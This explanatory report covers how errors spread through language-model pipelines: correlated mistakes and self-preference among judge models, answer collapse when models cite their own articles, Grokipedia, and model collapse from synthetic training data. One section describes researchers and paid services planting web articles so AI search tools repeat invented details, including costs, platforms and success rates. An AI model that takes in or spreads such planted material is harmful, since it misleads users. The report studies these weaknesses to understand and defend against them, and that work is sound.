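Singh and Pawar used the Gemini pipeline to test where checks should go. With no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final reports. A single check after the Reviewer reduced that to 58.4%, while checks at every hand-off reduced it to 16.2%. The share of reports with no planted errors was 20.0% with the single check and 68.6% with checks at every hand-off.

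The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but its comparison was not a fair test of timing. The final check could flag errors but not correct them, so it could hardly have reduced the number left in the reports. In the GPT-4o-mini pipeline, the matching program found 67.1% of the errors at the last stage. Sending flagged reports back for correction might have removed many of those errors.

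Checking early is still worthwhile, because figures are easiest to match while they are raw, and correcting them then prevents wrong calculations later. The gate after the Researcher accounted for nearly all the benefit, so a developer who can include only one gate should put it there.

In about a third of the cases the gates caught, the next model removed the false figure without supplying the correct one, which left a gap in the report. A model that rated the reports for internal consistency gave the gated ones 3.93 out of 5 and those with only a final check 4.44. It had no access to the correct values, so a coherent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

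The gates also had an advantage that most pipelines can't have, because they held the correct values in advance. A ministry, for example, needs a summary of residents' comments because it doesn't already know what every resident wrote. When there are no correct values to check against, developers usually ask another language model to do the checking.

### When two models miss the same error

Suppose two checkers each miss an error with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is

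$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two checkers each miss a fraction $p$ of errors, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the fraction that gets past both is $p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$. The first term is the fraction that would get past both if their misses were independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. For example, if each checker misses 10% of errors, 1% get past both when $\rho = 0$. At $\rho = 0.6$, 6.4% get past both, so the second checker catches only about a third of the errors that the first one missed. At $\rho = 1$ it catches none of them.

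In *The Invisible Handshake*, a United Nations University opinion piece, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that people who pass text from one AI system to another for a second opinion get "an illusion of independent validation". The article presents no data, but several studies have measured how much models' errors overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%, though that comparison assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't ρ. But this overlap is the one that matters when a second model grades the first, because the grader will mark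 a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

The correlation is usually lower than 0.6. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge the same true-or-false claims. They took verdicts both from the models' answers and from probes, which are simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation averaged 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

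In their financial study, Singh and Pawar also asked several models to find the 346 planted errors in the Researcher's text without sources. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 23 of the same errors, but they shared 45, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.33. With that correlation, if two checkers each missed 10% of errors, about 4% of errors would get past both.

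Using a different company's model does little to reduce the overlap. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind of probe, the share was slightly higher across families. The formula shows why the benefit is small. If each checker misses 10% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each checker's miss rate, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces them to 2.0%, so a more accurate checker usually helps more than one from a different family.

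More accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even for models from different companies with different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that corrects for agreement due to high accuracy alone. A more accurate pair of checkers can still miss fewer errors. Two checkers with a 5% miss rate and a correlation of 0.5 would both miss 2.6% of errors, fewer than the weaker pair with a correlation of 0.33. But the second checker adds less, and most other models would also miss the errors that remain.

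Adding more checkers runs into the same problem. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\rho}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

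Adding more judges of the same kind never raises the effective number of independent judges above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. On one of the three main datasets, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two, the best single judge clearly beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

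The correct answer in that test was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on. Some of the panel's "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, so agreement between models could be more reliable on plain matters of fact. Even so, an official should not treat several models' approval of a briefing as several separate confirmations.

### Models judging their own text

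Pipelines often use the same model to write a text and to check it. This adds self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text or similar text. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models showed the effect, and it appeared both with and without a scoring guide.

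The comparison uses the same answer each time, so a model can't score as biased simply for writing good answers. But if a model has learned something false, it will tend both to write it and to approve it, and the measure also counts this as self-preference.

Earlier findings are more mixed. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) pointed out that a model may rate its own answers highly because they really are better, and so compared its ratings with separate "gold" judgments. *UDA* (2025) found that some judges overrated their own answers while others underrated them, with a range from −38% to +90% on one benchmark.

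Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pose the most serious challenge in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and measured how often the judge still favoured it. When they replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model, the judge often favoured that one too. On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they measured when repeating four earlier studies, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, as with Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model whose rate on one benchmark fell from 43.5% to 22.9%. Most of the models were small or are now old, and the study did not cover the newer ones that Ansari and colleagues tested.

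The remedy depends on why a judge model approves bad answers. Switching to a different model will fix the problem if the judge favours its own text. But if the judge can't tell good answers from bad on hard questions, a different model of similar ability will approve many of the same bad answers.

Similarity between models also matters when a model judges another model's answers. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade written answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the analysis accounted for those models' accuracy.

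### How much diverse models, debate and sources help

A second model still catches errors that the first one misses. Gorbett and colleagues found that disagreement from a second model exposed about two-fifths of the more accurate model's errors. In the financial study, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 72.5% of the planted errors and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 75.7%. Together they caught 87.0%, counting every error that either one flagged. Qwen3.5-397B, the strongest model in the test, matched that alone, and adding DeepSeek raised its figure to 92.8%. These percentages leave out false alarms, which increase when a pipeline accepts flags from either model.

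Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, confirms that a diverse group of models beats a group of similar ones when the members are equally good. But if every model gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can help. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so pairwise figures can make a large panel look safer than it is. Because only 17 problems are involved, the true excess over the prediction could be smaller or larger.

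Models can also debate, criticising each other's answers before settling on one. The same limit applies whenever they settle on an answer that one of them had already given. Du and colleagues showed in 2024 that debate can improve reasoning, but Singh and Pawar point out that in such debates all the models start from the same facts. Models that had read only the Writer's report could not find out by debating that the Researcher's figure was wrong. Neither Chen nor Singh and Pawar measured how much debate reduces errors passed down a pipeline, so its benefit there is unknown.

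Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Depending on the dataset, this test detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. It cannot detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

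Access to sources helps in those cases. In the Researcher's text, the matching program, which had the correct values, caught 91.9% of the planted errors, while GPT-4o, judging only by plausibility, caught 72.0%. Part of the gap may come from comparing a program with a model, but the errors GPT-4o missed were hard to catch without sources because the numbers looked plausible. Jamshidi and colleagues also tested a model that could retrieve documents before answering. Its accuracy was 0.815 in one comparison and 0.798 in another, both higher than the three-model chain's 0.769.

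The ministry could therefore catch more errors by giving its checking model the 4,000 replies than by adding a third or fourth model that reads only the briefing. The checker could then count the objections and correct a wrong total. It would be less likely to notice that dialysis patients had been left out, because it checks the claims in the press release and none of them is about dialysis.

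## Published output that returns through search

The chatbot found the ministry's press release through search. This route becomes a loop when someone publishes the chatbot's answer and another model retrieves that page. The loop can break at any step, since most chatbot answers never become web pages, most pages never rank well, and models leave some of the pages they retrieve out of their answers.

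A page that does get through can strongly influence an answer, because the answer may draw on very few pages. *What Drives AI Citations?*, which followed 651 queries over three months of 2026, found that ChatGPT cited an average of two pages per answer and Gemini cited ten. These numbers depend heavily on the questions. Using a different set, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) counted 12.6 citations per question for ChatGPT in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*.

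An article in Search Engine Journal describes a loop that seems to have formed by accident. An AI search tool reported a "Perspectives" update to Google's ranking system in September 2025, but no such update took place. When the article's author questioned the model further, it seemed to have enough information to reject the claim but had relied on the retrieved pages instead. The author's theory is that the false claim first appeared in one AI-written article, and that sites which publish automatically then copied it from one another. The author bases this on experience of similar cases and did not trace the copies.

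### Feeding a model its own articles

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith simulated the loop, starting from GPT-5.2's ten varied answers to a question about Twitch streamers. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with retrieved documents.) They had the model expand one of its answers into an online article, replaced one of the original sources with the article, asked the question ten more times, and repeated the process. By the fifth round, all ten answers named the same streamers. One streamer who had appeared in half the original answers was now in all of them, and another who had appeared often was in none.

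Druck and Smith ran three versions of this simulation, which differ in how quickly the model's own articles displace the original sources. They used two kinds of question. Entity questions ask for named things, such as restaurants or video games, and count as collapsed when all ten answers name the same ones. Editorial questions are open-ended, such as how to improve one's personal branding, and count as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judges every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. The table gives the share of questions that had collapsed in the first and last rounds with GPT-5.2 Chat, the variant ChatGPT used at the time.

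| Simulation | What changes each round | Entity questions | Editorial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All (10 rounds) | New articles replace every source | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One (20 rounds) | One new article replaces one original source | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search (30 rounds) | One new article joins a pool, and software retrieves the ten most relevant passages | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

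Together, the experiments, which also covered Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, included 1,528 runs on 1,019 different questions, and 1,216 of the runs (79.6%) ended in collapse. The entity results are cleaner because up to a third of the editorial questions in the table had collapsed before the model was given any of its own articles. In the largest experiment, which ran the Search version on 742 entity questions, collapse rose from 7% to 74%. Without new articles, the answers kept their normal variety.

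Names disappear partly because of sampling. If a streamer appears in one answer out of ten, the chance that ten new answers all omit them is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If only one answer becomes an article, the chance is 90%. Once a name is gone from the sources, only the model's weights can bring it back. The model also overrepresents common names. Those that appeared in about half of the sources already appeared in nearly every answer.

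Luck largely determines which names survive. Nine runs of the Twitch question ended with nine different line-ups. In a run on the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* was in all ten answers at the start and in none by round 10. Names that began in every answer dropped out about 7% to 10% of the time, and rarer names dropped out much more often. Someone who asked the question repeatedly at the end of such a run would get the same list each time and could easily mistake it for a consensus.

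When one of the model's own articles replaced one of the five to ten original sources, the share of collapsed entity questions rose from 3% to 22.8% in one round. Replacing every source raised it to 28.7%, so a single replacement produced about three-quarters of the full increase.

### Whether models favour their own pages

The first article had so much influence because the model kept citing it. When the sources included one article the model had written, it cited that article 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for an original source that a detector classified as AI-generated and 7.4% for one classified as human-written.

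These articles had an advantage because the model had written them to answer that exact question. To account for this, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The self-written articles scored higher on most of them, especially on answering the question directly. But among sources with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and the others 13.3%. In a regression that included all eight scores, being self-written added 26 percentage points to a source's citation rate, with no increase for AI-written sources in general.

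Druck and Smith suggest that this is self-preference, like the tendency of judge models to favour their own answers. It may be, but the articles had another advantage that the quality scores probably don't capture. Each one expands an answer that the same model had just given from the same sources, so it gathers the main points of the other sources in one place and matches what the model was likely to say anyway. A careful person's summary of those sources might be cited just as often. In the Search simulation, retrieving shorter passages led to less collapse, which fits the idea that the model selects articles because they contain a complete, ready-made answer.

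Giving the model an article that a different model wrote from the same sources would settle this. Druck and Smith list that test as future work. When Roytburg and colleagues ran the equivalent test on judge models, most of the apparent self-preference disappeared. A web full of articles by many different models would offer some protection if models favour only their own text, but much less if they favour any page that neatly sums up the others.

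The simulations also leave out most of the web and add no new outside pages during a run, so by the end of a Search run the pool can hold about 30 of the model's own articles and far fewer originals. In reality, people keep publishing pages about Twitch streamers, which would slow the collapse or prevent it. Druck and Smith left out factual questions, because answers to those should agree. They ran most questions only once, and they used the companies' programming interfaces with a simple instruction, whereas commercial chatbots may already filter out near-duplicates.

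Some evidence suggests that the live web has not reached this state. The detector GPTZero classified about 39% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in January 2026 as AI-generated, and the figure was 42.7% in June. Yet when the model worked from those January pages, it gave identical lists for only about 3% of the entity questions. Answers can evidently vary even when a large share of the sources is AI-written, at least while the pages come from many writers and models.

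Druck and Smith's finding that one well-made page can change an answer calls for extra care because they have a commercial interest in it, as it is good advertising for Graphite's services. Some of the questions also came from the company's own tool for tracking prompts. However, Druck and Smith have released their raw data, and the effect is large enough that an outside team could confirm or refute it with fairly little work.

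### Correct answers from fewer independent sources

Loss of variety is easy to see when ten answers name the same ten games, but much harder to see when a question has one right answer and the model keeps giving it.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, studied this case at NAVER, a South Korean search company. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from a standard test collection and fetched ten Google results for each. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model of the kind a content farm might use, then wrote 20 articles per question. Each article merged a random selection of the Google results into a page optimised for search. The researchers added these articles to each question's Google results one at a time, until 20 of the 30 pages were synthetic.

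Two systems ranked the pool. BM25, a long-established formula, scores a page by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight. The other system was a language model that judged relevance. When half the pool was synthetic, synthetic pages took 68% of the top ten places under BM25 and 76% under the language model. When 67% of the pool was synthetic, they took about 80% under both, and the answering model gave them 87% of its citations under BM25 and 82% under the language model.

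Accuracy started at about 68% and stayed between 67.7% and 70.9% throughout, so people who wanted only the answer to one of these questions were no worse off. The judge model found the right answer in 67% of the synthetic articles, compared with 52% of the Google results.

The user loses the value of agreement between sources. If eight of ten pages are rewrites of the other two, the ten provide little more evidence than the two. By the formula Kohli applied to models used as judges, ten sources whose errors have an average correlation of 0.8 count for about $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.8) \approx 1.2$ independent ones.

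The weakness appears only when the original source contains an error. Suppose the ministry reports 1,900 objections in its press release, finds that the number was 2,900 and corrects the page. Twenty online articles based on the first version still give the old figure. A chatbot that retrieves ten pages will find 1,900 on nine of them, and the corrected page will look like the outlier. A benchmark of old questions with fixed answers cannot detect this problem, because its answers never need correcting.

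Yu and colleagues describe their result as a collapse of diversity, but they measured only the share of synthetic pages. The loss of independence results from how they made the articles. A model that drew on fresh interviews or data could write pages that add new information. They also treat the Google results as human-written, though some probably were not.

In a second scenario, the team added misleading articles. To make them, the model wrote an engaging draft without seeing the Google results, then replaced correct names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. With BM25 ranking, these pages took 24% of the top ten places when they made up half the pool, and 19% when they made up two-thirds. The language-model ranker kept them below 0.1%. Even with BM25, they received no more than 0.5% of the answering model's citations.

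Yu and colleagues report that accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, and conclude that pollution harms the final answers. This 2.6-point fall may be mostly noise. With the language-model ranker, accuracy dropped by 1.8 points in a round when misleading pages made up only 0.02% of the top results, so changes of about that size evidently happen by chance.

The scenario was also an easy test for the rankers. The optimised articles contained distinctive keywords from the original pages, while the misleading ones came from a model that had never seen those pages. The rankers may have placed the misleading articles low because they matched the question poorly, without detecting anything false. A copy of a good page with one figure changed would be a harder test.

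### Grokipedia

The clearest real case of chatbots' answers drawing on AI-written reference text involves Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's xAI. It opened in October 2025 with roughly 885,000 articles and had more than six million by the following summer.

In January 2026 the Guardian put more than a dozen questions to ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.2, and found nine citations of Grokipedia, according to 80 Level's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia as Source*. The citations appeared in answers on fairly obscure subjects. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* mentions the Iranian government's links to the telecoms company MTN-Irancell, and the historian Richard Evans, an expert witness in the libel case over David Irving's Holocaust denial. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when the Guardian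 asked about media bias against Donald Trump. OpenAI replied that the model draws on a broad range of public sources and applies safety filters.

A dozen hand-picked questions can show that ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, but not how often. Ahrefs, which sells search-optimisation software, checked ChatGPT's answers to 13.6 million prompts. It found Grokipedia cited in about 263,000 of the answers (1.9%) and the English Wikipedia in 2.9 million (21%). beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes these figures from a report by The Verge. AI tools from Google, Perplexity and Microsoft had also begun to cite Grokipedia.

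Two months later, *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) reported that several AI systems had together cited Grokipedia 356,200 times and Wikipedia 24.9 million times, a ratio of 1 to 70. The same company estimated that search engines sent Wikipedia 1,615 times as many page views as they sent Grokipedia. Grokipedia was a minor source by either measure, but AI systems used it far more, relative to Wikipedia, than people did.

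A chatbot that cites both Wikipedia and Grokipedia for a fact has often checked only one independent source, though it may appear to have checked two. Grok copied hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia's articles, as the licence allows, and then added to them. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that more than half of Grokipedia's entries largely imitate Wikipedia's. Law compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subject using a measure of similarity in meaning. The average score was 0.79, compared with about 0.62 for mismatched pairs.

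Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin compared nearly 18,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia entries and found a substantial group of Grokipedia entries that differed markedly from Wikipedia in sourcing and political leaning. Indicator found that the rewritten entries are often about sensitive topics and rely on less reputable sources. A chatbot user who sees Grokipedia cited under an answer can't tell whether the answer came from a rewritten entry.

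In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports finding 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him. A second article gives him 19 years in minor league baseball, because Grok merged him with another Bill Adair, a player who died in 2002. Both articles are labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Adair also credits the site with finding details that Wikipedia lacks.

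Readers can suggest changes to Grokipedia, but Grok decides which to accept. By early 2026 Grok was also making more than three-quarters of the suggestions, according to *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (CJR, 2026), an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. Grok accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so it was not approving its own work automatically, but a model's review of its own edits is still a weak check.

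Grokipedia's editing then stopped. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit and found essentially no decisions after 24 April. On the entry for ChatGPT, the site approved 12 suggestions that day and left every later one "in review". By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting across the sample. To check whether Grok was still changing articles without showing the edits, DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date, and found no changes to the text. The entry on SpaceX still did not mention the company's stock market flotation in June.

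The public record of edits had become unreliable too. After what looks like a mass rewrite in March, the log listed many accepted suggestions as rejected. Nine of ten accepted edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to contain them. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September. So for about five months, chatbots could retrieve pages that nobody was maintaining, and nothing on the site indicated this. DiResta and Robertson did not measure how often chatbots' answers used outdated text.

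Search ranking seems to have limited the damage. Grokipedia began to lose places in Google's results in late January or early February 2026. ChatGPT and Google's two AI search features started recommending it less often at the same time, according to an analyst quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility*. The same site reported in *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) that the fall continued into April. Google's AI features could be expected to follow its search ranking, but the drop in ChatGPT's recommendations suggests that a ranking decision at one company can weaken the loop at another, though OpenAI may have reached its own judgment about the site.

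### Pages planted for models to find

Grokipedia's publisher was open about what the site was. Other people publish pages so that chatbots will repeat them, and several experiments have tested how well this works. The journalist's made-up blog in the OECD's case was one success. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, ran a larger test on ten AI search tools, six of them Chinese.

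They chose three topics: a concept they had invented, a product they had invented, and an opinion on an existing subject. ChatGPT drafted the articles and the researchers edited them, so this was a live test of the whole loop from model to web to model. They published 27 articles on nine public platforms that the tools already cited often and that let ordinary users post. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers so that the team could recognise its content in an answer even without a citation. They then questioned all ten tools every day for a week.

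| Topic | Tools that cited an article within seven days | Later answers with a citation | Later answers with a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The last two columns count only answers from the day a tool first cited an article on that topic onward, so they exclude tools that never cited one. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. Most attempts to place the opinion and the product failed, and even a citation often had little effect on the text of the answer. Perplexity cited articles about the invented concept in 37.1% of its later answers but never repeated any of the planted details.

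Liu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to competition. Nobody else had written about the invented concept, so a tool that searched for it found their articles or nothing. The opinion had to compete with everything already online. The product also faced competition, even though it was as new as the concept, because the team asked which product suits a certain need and which one to buy, and plenty of real products have pages that answer those questions. The test included only one topic of each kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

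The results also do not support the idea that self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own writing, determines what it cites on the live web. ChatGPT had drafted the articles, yet it cited the invented concept in only 35% of its later answers, the lowest rate among the eight tools that cited it at all. Grok's rate was 93.7%. This evidence is weak because the researchers' editing may have changed the style and each tool searches the web differently.

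Which site carries a page seems to matter more. When a tool already cited a platform often, articles there appeared in its answers sooner than matched articles elsewhere. On the team's own WordPress site, 40 posts received no citations within a week. Some tools heavily cite sites owned by their parent company. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's sites, nearly 14 times the share that other tools gave them. Baidu may simply index its own sites more fully, but one company can still control both the site where a text appears and the model that finds it.

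Ahrefs ran a similar test in December 2025 with an invented maker of luxury paperweights. It spread conflicting stories about the company and asked eight AI tools 56 questions. PPC Land reports that almost every tool used false details from other sites, even though the company's official page denied them. Ahrefs concluded that AI tools favor false information over true information. A critic replied that the experiment did not show this, and the critic has a point, because the company had no history that would mark its official page as more trustworthy than the other sites. A real company with years of coverage would be harder to misrepresent.

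Planting material for AI search tools to cite is now a paid service. Liu and colleagues bought one package for $14, and the seller put 13 posts about a made-up research topic on five platforms. The first posts went up within half an hour, and one AI search tool cited the material within an hour. This was a single purchase, and sellers' success rates are unknown. Propaganda outlets have the same tools and larger budgets. Russian networks already exploit chatbots' reliance on web pages, according to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*. If the Fudan results carry over to politics, such networks would do best with claims too obscure or too new for any reliable outlet to have covered, and worst on subjects that the press covers heavily. A chatbot repeating a falsehood would then be stronger evidence of a gap in coverage than of any general power to steer the model.

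In June 2026 Google extended its spam policies to attempts to manipulate AI answers. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites Cornell Tech research on why manipulative material is hard to stop at the source. Such a policy also applies only when someone has tried to manipulate the answers. The ministry's press release would not break it, because the ministry published the page in good faith.

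## Training models on the output of models

The ministry's press release can also end up in a training set. If much of the training text comes from earlier models, the new model can lose rare cases and then accuracy, which is called model collapse. Researchers disagree about how likely this is in practice, largely because they assume different things about what developers do with their older data.

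### A bell curve that shrinks

The simplest example uses only numbers. We start with M measurements from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², a measure of how spread out the values are. In each round, we fit a new bell curve to the current values, draw M new values from it and discard the old ones.

The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the data most probable. It slightly underestimates the spread because it measures distances from the sample's own average, which lies closer to the sample than the true average does. On average, the fitted variance is (M − 1)/M times the true one, a standard result that Turgeman and Tirer (2026) restate in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. The same factor applies in every round, so the expected variance after n rounds is

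$$E[\sigma_n^2] = \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^n$$

With M = 100, each round removes 1% of the variance on average, and 100 rounds leave about 37%.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays at σ² however long the process runs. The curve still collapses, because the variance in each individual run shrinks to zero, as Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. This happens because the errors multiply. An estimate that is 10% too high followed by one that is 10% too low gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the two don't quite cancel. After 100 rounds with M = 100, a typical run keeps about 36% of the original variance, while a minority of runs with much larger variances hold the average at 100%. Without the correction, a typical run keeps about 13%.

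The process is slow when each round uses many samples. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of rounds before the spread disappears grows roughly in proportion to M, the number of samples per round. With a billion samples per round, this kind of error alone would take something like a billion rounds to eliminate the spread.

### Why rare cases go first

Text is more like a set of categories than a bell curve. Suppose a model learns only how often each concern appears in the ministry's 4,000 replies, then writes 4,000 new replies in the same proportions. Eleven of the original replies mention dialysis. By chance, the next set may contain eight or fourteen that do, and the next model learns from that new number. If the count reaches zero, it stays there, because such a model gives no probability to a concern that was not in its training data. The count for a concern that 2,000 people raised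 also drifts, but it starts much further from zero.

For a rare item that appears λ times in the original data, the mathematics of Suresh and colleagues gives the probability that it has vanished after k rounds as approximately

$$P(\text{forgotten}) \approx e^{-\lambda g_k}$$

where $g_k$ is a number between 1/k and 3/k. Working this out for a few cases gives the following table.

| Appearances in the original data | Forgotten after 10 rounds | Forgotten after 100 rounds |
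|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 98% |
| 11 (the dialysis patients) | 15% | 81% |
| 100 | almost never | 14% |

An item that is ten times as common lasts about ten times as long. Real language models give some probability to almost any sentence, so a lost item can occasionally return. But they also make errors that this calculation leaves out.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of error. Statistical error comes from finite samples, as in the table, and is the only kind that larger samples reduce. Expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. Approximation error comes from the training procedure.

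### The 2024 experiment

A paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known. They took OPT-125m, a language model from Meta that was small even then, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original, and repeated the process for several generations.

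The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. In later generations, perplexity on real text rose, though the models kept part of what they had learned. In one example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled passage on church architecture, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

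When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly. Later reports of inevitable collapse often omit this result.

The experiment probably lost rare material faster because it generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. This put unusual wording at a disadvantage even before any sampling error. In other experiments, reported in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that models deteriorated faster when trained on text generated at a low temperature, which also favours the most probable tokens.

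### Replacing data or adding to it

In the main version of the 2024 experiment, each generation's output replaced the previous training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared this with accumulation, in which new synthetic data is added to the original data and all earlier synthetic data.

The difference is easiest to see in their analysis of linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between inputs and an output. If c is the expected error of the first model, the error of the nth is

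$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \leq c\,\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

Each round adds noise. With replacement, the next model receives all of it, on top of the noise from earlier rounds. With accumulation, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise contributes only 1/i² as much to the squared error. After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original under replacement and 1.55 times under accumulation. Under accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64 times the original, however many rounds follow.

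Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ran the comparison on small language models trained on children's stories. When synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, the test error rose every time, and by the eighth round the largest model was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When synthetic stories were added to the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell. Models trained on equally large but fully synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly, so dataset size alone does not explain the difference. The "real" stories had come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tested how closely later models matched the original data rather than human writing.

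A model can lose detail even when its error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated data for a model that generates faces, the error rose slowly, and the faces kept broad features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and other accessories. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard assumptions, but also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

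*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks to zero. This doesn't contradict the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because the two studies test different things. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one, and compares the mixture with real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues test whether errors grow without limit over many rounds. A model trained on a mixture can do worse than one trained only on real data while its error still stays below a fixed limit.

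The word "collapse" covers both results. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists definitions from the literature that range from any increase in error to a catastrophic one, and includes the disappearance of rare data as a separate meaning. A 64% increase in error counts as collapse under the definition that includes any increase. A developer who already has all the real text available needs to know whether adding synthetic text to it would produce a better model, and neither comparison quite measures that.

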